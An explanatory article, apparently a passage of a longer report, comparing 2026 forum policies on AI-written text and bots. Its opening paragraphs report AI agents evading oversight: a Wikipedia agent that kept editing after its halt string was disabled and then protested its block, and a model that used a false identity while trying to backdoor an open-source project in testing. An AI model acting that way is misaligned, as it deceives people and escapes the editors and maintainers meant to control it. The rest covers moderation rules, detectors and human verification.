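A similar dispute began on Wikipedia within a month. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes another OpenClaw agent, which wrote articles on subjects such as AI safety. When editors flagged its writing on 6 March, it admitted to being an AI. An editor stopped it with the character string that halts Claude, and another blocked the account. Days later, the agent answered a question about its purpose and named its supposed operator. An editor tried the string again, but it failed, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code.

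The agent then wrote a formal complaint about the editor's conduct, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment and objecting to the word "clanker". After editors removed its last way to post on Wikipedia, it continued on its own blog. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes its protest that editors had "interrogated" it about whether it was real enough to choose its own subjects.

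It is no clearer in this case how autonomously the agent acted. The operator said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, and Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) concludes that it was performing at its owner's request. That conclusion goes further than his remark, which concerns the writing afterwards and does not explain the formal complaint. Editors reported a second suspected agent on 19 March, and it stopped editing without protest.

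Some later incidents were more serious but were not quarrels. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, during a test, the model used a false second identity when an open-source project challenged it. *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports an intrusion. In a Mastodon post on 14 November, Matias (2026) linked to Shambaugh's story and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents. He expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

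Most rejected AI code leads to no dispute. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular software projects and found requests marked as slop in 76 of them. Submitters protested in about 73 cases (4.1%), including polite requests to reconsider. The study does not separate agents from people, and it could miss an attack published elsewhere. The number of marked requests rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. At July's level, a 4.1% rate would mean about 14 protests a month.

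## The rules Hacker News and Reddit adopted in March 2026

In March 2026, Hacker News and Reddit both changed their rules because of machine-written posts. Hacker News banned comments that AI had written or edited, even if a person posted them. Reddit began checking whether suspicious accounts were run by people, but accepted that people would use AI to write.

Hacker News prohibits comments edited by a chatbot, even if a non-native English speaker used it only to correct grammar. Reddit allows this, and also allows users to post a chatbot's entire answer, unless the subreddit has its own rule against it.

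### Why Hacker News banned AI editing

Hacker News members discussed the new rule in a thread that usefulposter titled with the rule's wording, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*. The thread drew 4,102 points and 1,582 comments in about a day.

The site's moderator, who posts as dang, said he included AI editing in the rule to protect the people who do it. He had seen many members run a comment through ChatGPT to fix the grammar and spelling, without realising how badly readers would take it, and then get "flamed" for it. He did not want people who worried about their English to suffer for trying to improve it, and he said the same applied to disabled users, for different reasons.

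If readers attack people for polishing their comments with a chatbot, a forum can discourage either the polishing or the attacks. Hacker News chose to discourage the polishing, which is easier because writers who know the rule can avoid attacks without a moderator's help. But the rule protects only writers who read the guidelines before posting, and only if readers are kinder to clumsy English than to a chatbot's.

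Some members doubted that they would. One, who has dyslexia and speaks English as a second language, said readers had downvoted an earlier account for its grammar and style. Others replied that nobody could know that, because votes come without reasons. Another member argued that banning a writing aid creates a barrier of the kind described by the social model of disability, the view that people are disabled by barriers others put in their way. Someone replied that it is more hostile to make dyslexic people feel they need a machine to produce perfect prose, since they had taken part in online discussions for decades without one. Someone answered that they had been "nitpicked to death for just as long".

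The only evidence anyone offered for the rule was an earlier thread in which readers said they preferred a non-native speaker's own version of a post to the one he had polished with a language model. This is weak support, because people who compare two drafts after the writer has explained himself are probably more generous than people skimming a page of comments.

The wording also leaves a lot unclear. A member asked whether looking up synonyms with a chatbot would count as AI editing. Several members ask a chatbot to list their mistakes and then correct the text themselves, which may or may not count. dang said that moderators apply all the site's guidelines with judgement and deliberately keep them imprecise. A commenter who teaches at a university saw an advantage in a complete ban, because students who hand in a chatbot's essay often say they only used it to translate, and a ban avoids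 that argument.

Hacker News is unusual in banning AI text across its whole site. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a comparison of platforms' rules, found that only a few platforms do this and that they more commonly allow AI content and label it. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, bans AI-generated and AI-assisted content everywhere except in users' profiles. Yelp bans using AI to draft or revise reviews. Medium allows articles written entirely by AI but does not promote them.

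### A rule against accusations

Hacker News member BeetleB wanted a second rule, against calling other people's comments "AI slop". BeetleB wrote that such remarks start "pointless debates" about whether the writer used a language model, and distract readers more than the original comment did. Hacker News already tells members not to post shallow dismissals of other people's work, and someone in the main thread argued that picking on the use of AI is a shallow dismissal.

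Some subreddits restrict accusations of AI use. r/aiArt, a forum for AI pictures, forbids members from questioning whether an image was made with AI tools, according to Liu and colleagues. The rule has little downside there, because members are expected to accept AI images. A forum that bans AI text depends partly on its members to point it out, but it could still ask them to report suspicious comments privately and say nothing in public.

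In July 2026, dang described a plan to do something similar for submitted articles and other posts. When members flag a post as unsuitable, the site would ask them to choose a reason, and one option would be that they think AI wrote it. A member asked whether this meant AI-written articles broke the rules, since the March ban covered only text posted on Hacker News itself. Dang said he was not sure yet, but that it would follow from what he had said.

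A private flag avoids an argument in the thread and gives moderators a record of how often readers suspect AI. It also gives the writer less chance to deny the accusation, because they may never hear about it.

In the same discussion, dang said that readers were "developing allergic sensitivities" to language that sounds like a chatbot's. He expected models to keep learning from human writing and readers to keep learning to recognise the models. Once a reader reacts this way, the text goes into a "low-status bucket", whatever its merits. He said writers can avoid the stigma by writing the text themselves, but that works only if readers can tell. Jenny Campbell, the deaf Reddit user, says she wrote her own text, and readers still accused her of using AI.

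Several replies to dang objected to the words "allergy" and "status". One member, grayclhn, who reviews technical documents at work, said it is impossible to give useful feedback on an AI-written one because the reviewer can't tell whether a mistake means the author misunderstands the subject or just failed to check the machine's work. Later in the thread, grayclhn regretted spending time answering "a clearly ai-written comment", but the person who had posted it denied that it was AI-written.

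### Reddit's labels

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced its approach on 25 March under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Many automated accounts are harmless, such as those that post reminders or convert units. Reddit now labels these "[App]" and removes automated accounts that break its rules.

Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two versions of the label, in use from 31 March. Reddit marks software built with its own tools as "Developer Platform App" and other permitted automated accounts as "App". The label appears on the account's profile, whereas Reddit had previously labelled only the content of apps built with its tools. Reddit notified accounts it had identified as automated and asked developers to register the rest. It also encouraged people who automate some of their posting to use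 a separate account for it.

The labels help readers recognise bots whose operators register them. An operator who wants a bot to pass for a person will not register it, so Reddit also needs a way to find unregistered bots.

### What a human check can establish

Reddit may ask an account to prove that a person is behind it if the account behaves like software, for example by posting unusually fast. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Huffman called such checks "rare" and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail.

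Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Huffman's assessment of three verification methods. The first is a passkey, a digital key stored on a phone or other device, which the owner typically unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. Reddit learns that someone unlocked the device but not who it was. Huffman admits that this shows only that "a human probably did something". It also doesn't show that each account belongs to a different person.

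Someone running 30 accounts could therefore pass the check 30 times. An operator could also unlock the passkey and then hand the account back to the software. The University of Zurich researchers on r/changemyview would have had little difficulty passing, since a team member already reviewed every comment.

A second method is to have an outside company confirm from biometric data that a user is human. Huffman's example was World ID, which scans people with a device called an orb. This could in principle limit each person to one verified account, but users have to trust the company with the scan. Sam Altman, who runs the company, also heads OpenAI, which pays for access to Reddit's forums.

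The third method is a government identity document. Huffman called it the least secure and least private option, and said that governments in countries such as the UK and Australia require it.

Privacy matters on Reddit because people post about illnesses, affairs and abusive partners under names that nobody they know would recognise. Huffman promised that no system Reddit uses will reveal a user's real identity to Reddit, or their username and activity to the company doing the check. If Reddit keeps this promise, the checks will mainly burden honest users whose behaviour looks automated. They have to complete a check or risk restrictions on an account they may have had for years.

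Reddit says it removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before other users encounter them. That is more than 36 million a year, but it counts only the accounts Reddit catches, so it doesn't measure how many bots remain. It also includes ordinary spam accounts, and one spammer can create thousands.

Huffman did not object to people using AI to write, although he called it "annoying". He argued that slop existed before AI, and that Reddit's votes and moderators deal with it better than most sites can.

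### What Reddit has done since

By July, Reddit was asking for verification from any account its systems flagged as possibly automated, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*. Its updated detection software was stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. If that figure and the 100,000 daily account removals cover the same kind of spam, Reddit removes about four accounts for every post or comment it stops. This would fit its explanation that it checks for suspicious signs as soon as someone creates an account, so many accounts are removed before they can post.

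In August, Reddit announced the Rules Hub, which lets AI enforce subreddit rules (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Language models judge whether a post or comment violates the "intent" of a rule, whereas Reddit's older tool, Automod, mostly looks for particular words or patterns. Moderators decide whether the system flags a suspected violation for them or removes it automatically. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities and planned a wider release later in 2026.

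A language model can probably identify insults and adverts. A rule against AI writing is harder to enforce this way, because a comment's wording is often poor evidence of whether a person wrote it. A subreddit that automatically removed comments the model flagged as AI-written could delete a lot of human writing.

### What volunteers have to do

Reddit lets each community decide how to handle AI writing, so unpaid moderators have to write and enforce the rules. They were already doing so in the summer of 2023, when Lloyd and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators who together looked after more than 100 subreddits. Among 800 of the most popular subreddits, 20% had rules about AI at the time, and such rules soon became more common.

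Liu and colleagues sort the rules of creative subreddits into four types. Some subreddits ban AI content outright, and others allow it with limits, such as one AI post per person per week. Subreddits devoted to AI have their own requirements. For example, r/aianimeart accepts only AI images. The remaining subreddits have no rules that mention AI, so moderators have to apply older rules to it, such as those against plagiarism.

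The moderators in the 2023 interviews enforced their rules with several kinds of evidence:

- Twelve looked for telltale wording or other patterns in the post.
- Six checked the account's history, for example for a sudden change in writing style.
- Six pasted text into outside detectors, which they knew to be unreliable.
- Four relied on expert knowledge, as when a post on r/museum credits a 16th-century French painter nobody has heard of.

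Identifying and removing AI-generated posts takes time. When a network of AI bots targeted r/AskHistorians, its moderators could not remove the posts fast enough. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, where members write short fiction, found that one detector flagged every poem as AI. Moderators of r/changemyview used detectors but also tried to talk to the user before deciding.

Moderators also deal with people who mean well. One r/changemyview member, accused of using AI, explained that the forum required 500 characters, so they had "just asked ChatGPT to do it". The forum had set that minimum to make people put in effort, but a chatbot let them meet it without any. Three of the 15 moderators mentioned non-native speakers who used AI to improve their English. These moderators sympathised but said they would rather read the person's own words, much as dang did three years later.

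Eight of the 15 moderators worried about distrust between members. One, who moderated political discussion, complained that the mere possibility of AI use led people to accuse each other, and considered such accusations uncivil. A moderator might therefore have to remove both an AI-written comment and a rude reply accusing its author of using AI.

*Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) examined support in subreddits for people recovering from opioid misuse. AI-written replies there are especially hard to judge because they can follow a community's norms on the surface and still be inappropriate or risky for the person asking. For example, if a forum expects members to draw on their own recovery, a chatbot can comply only by making up a recovery story. Moderators usually look for posts that break the rules, but these replies may need checking because they seem to follow them. The researchers suggest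 adding a label that discourages AI replies to posts that ask for personal experience or medical expertise.

The people who do this work may also want stricter rules than other readers do. For *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 users of question-and-answer sites and interviewed 11. More active members seemed to favour strict regulation and labels, while less active ones preferred to let good material outcompete bad. The researchers present this tentatively, and they recruited volunteers, many through the same sites. If the pattern is real, it could help explain why moderators keep banning AI text that readers upvote.

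Strict rules can also turn moderators against the company that runs the site. Pang and colleagues note that Stack Overflow users have reported wrongful deletions under the site's AI policy, and that unclear AI policies contributed to a moderators' strike in 2023.

### Digg's two months

Digg, a site where members submit links and vote on them, was one of Reddit's main rivals in the 2000s. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought the brand back in 2025. According to TechSpot (2026), an open test version launched on 14 January 2026 and closed on 14 March, less than two weeks before Reddit announced its checks.

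In *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed an "unprecedented bot problem". Spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so posting a link there could raise a website's search ranking. They arrived within hours of the launch. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but Mezzell wrote that none of it was enough. He said a community platform has lost its foundation once people can't trust its votes and comments.

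Digg banned fewer accounts in two months than Reddit says it removes in a day, but fake accounts can overwhelm a new site more easily. A hundred fake votes would determine what appears at the top of a page where real members cast 50 votes, but would hardly matter where they cast 20,000. A ban on AI prose would not have helped Digg much, since fake votes contain no text, but a check limiting each person to one account might have.

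Bots were probably only part of the reason for the closure. Mezzell also admitted in his letter that Digg had underestimated how attached people are to the communities they already have. On X, the company said it had not found "the right product-market fit", Daily Dot reports. A former user writing on the blog Set Side B agreed that bots had pushed content but doubted the company's account of the internet, and pointed out that Digg had used AI summaries and partly automated moderation. Digg had also just dismissed much of its staff, which gave it a reason to emphasise a cause outside its control.

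Digg returned in May without trying to rebuild its forum. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* describes a site that follows 1,000 people in AI research, investment and media on X and picks out news from their posts.

### LessWrong's labelled blocks

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, introduced a third approach in the same month. Members may publish AI text in their posts if they put it in a block that names the model. The rule covers text that AI wrote, even if a person then revised it, and text that a person wrote and AI "substantially" revised. The moderators define "substantially" as "We'll know it when we see it." The rule doesn't cover light AI editing, or facts and arguments that someone found with AI's help but wrote up in their own words.

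LessWrong justifies this by treating writing as a kind of testimony. When someone writes that a result surprised them, readers assume a person was surprised. If a model added that sentence, the sentence misinforms readers about what the author thinks, even if everything else in the post is true.

Under LessWrong's 2025 policy, members who used AI to help them write were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and avoid an AI assistant's typical style. The moderators now say that this amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on established ones. Under the new policy, software automatically rejects posts by new and established users alike if the text outside the blocks scores too high on an AI-text detector, and the moderators have lowered the threshold.

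Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, objected to the policy because he dictates his drafts, has a model tidy them and then edits the result. Read literally, the policy would have required him to label several of his most popular posts as AI output. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and had scored zero on the detector. Nanda suggested letting authors vouch for their text, but a moderator said that even respected members too often misjudged how much a model had changed their meaning.

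One member's experience in the discussion seems to have proved the point. He dictated two-thirds of a long series, used a model to clean it up, and noticed nothing wrong with the result. He later reported that the transcripts were basically useless and that he was rewriting everything by hand, though he mostly blamed his overly sketchy dictation.

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, asked authors to disclose AI use but later gave up. According to the EA Forum (2026), disclosure failed because people who had used AI only for research added needless notices, while others posted low-effort AI text with a notice claiming they had substantially edited it. Since July, the site has run Pangram's detector on each post and used the result to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, leaving the rest unlabelled.

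| Site | AI corrects a person's grammar | A person posts AI's own text |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | Banned in comments, at moderators' discretion | Banned in comments |
| Reddit | Allowed unless the subreddit forbids it | Allowed unless the subreddit forbids it |
| LessWrong | Allowed if the changes are light | Allowed in a labelled block |
| EA Forum | Allowed | Allowed, usually with an automatic label |

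### Fewer bots

Reddit's approach is the only one of these designed mainly to reduce the number of bots, and the only one with a before-and-after figure. Hutchinson reports that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20% in a year. But the figure comes from Reddit, it covers all spam, and the checks had existed for only about three months of that year. Better detection software could explain the whole drop.

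A ban like the one on Hacker News can't do much about bots by itself. A moderator told Lloyd and colleagues, "Bots obviously don't read rules", and a Hacker News member predicted that people whose accounts were banned would open new ones. LessWrong's moderators review newcomers' first posts before publishing them, which probably works against bots, but a site the size of Reddit could not review them all by hand.

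### Less AI prose

Reddit's checks won't reduce the amount of AI prose that people post, and Huffman did not intend them to. The ban on Hacker News probably does reduce it, because some people follow rules they have read. Moderators in the 2023 interviews reported that AI content had declined after they banned it, but nobody verified this. At least one of them had seen the problem ease since early 2023, when ChatGPT was new and many people were trying it out, so a decline after a ban could be partly due to fewer people trying out ChatGPT.

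No published study appears to have compared Hacker News comments from before and after March 2026. Even that comparison would be incomplete, because the people most likely to obey the rules are those who only wanted their spelling corrected, while someone who posts a chatbot's opinions to win an argument has more reason to disguise them. The detectors at LessWrong and the EA Forum can also miss AI text.

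### Fewer false accusations

A ban that works can make accusations less accurate. The reader in the earlier example suspects 70% of AI comments and 10% of human ones. If AI writes 4% of a forum's comments, this reader's suspicions are right 23% of the time. If a ban halves AI's share, the suspicions are right 12.5% of the time. The number of people wrongly suspected hardly changes, and accusers can now say that the writer broke a rule.

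Hacker News might still have fewer accusations if readers come to trust that most members follow the rule. One member predicted "a culture of paranoia and a lot of false positives", while another expected people to keep getting better at recognising AI text. Nobody seems to have compared the number of accusations before and after the ban.

Passing one of Reddit's checks could help someone suspected of being a bot, but the usual accusation is that a person posted text written by AI, as Campbell's accusers said of her comment. Passing a check wouldn't disprove that, because a person with a passkey can still post AI text.

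A false positive on LessWrong delays or blocks a post, which is frustrating for the author but happens out of public view. On the EA Forum, readers see the mistaken label on the post until the author persuades a moderator to change it. Authors there can see the label while the post is still a draft, so an honest writer can dispute it before publishing, but someone hiding AI text can also keep revising until the label disappears.
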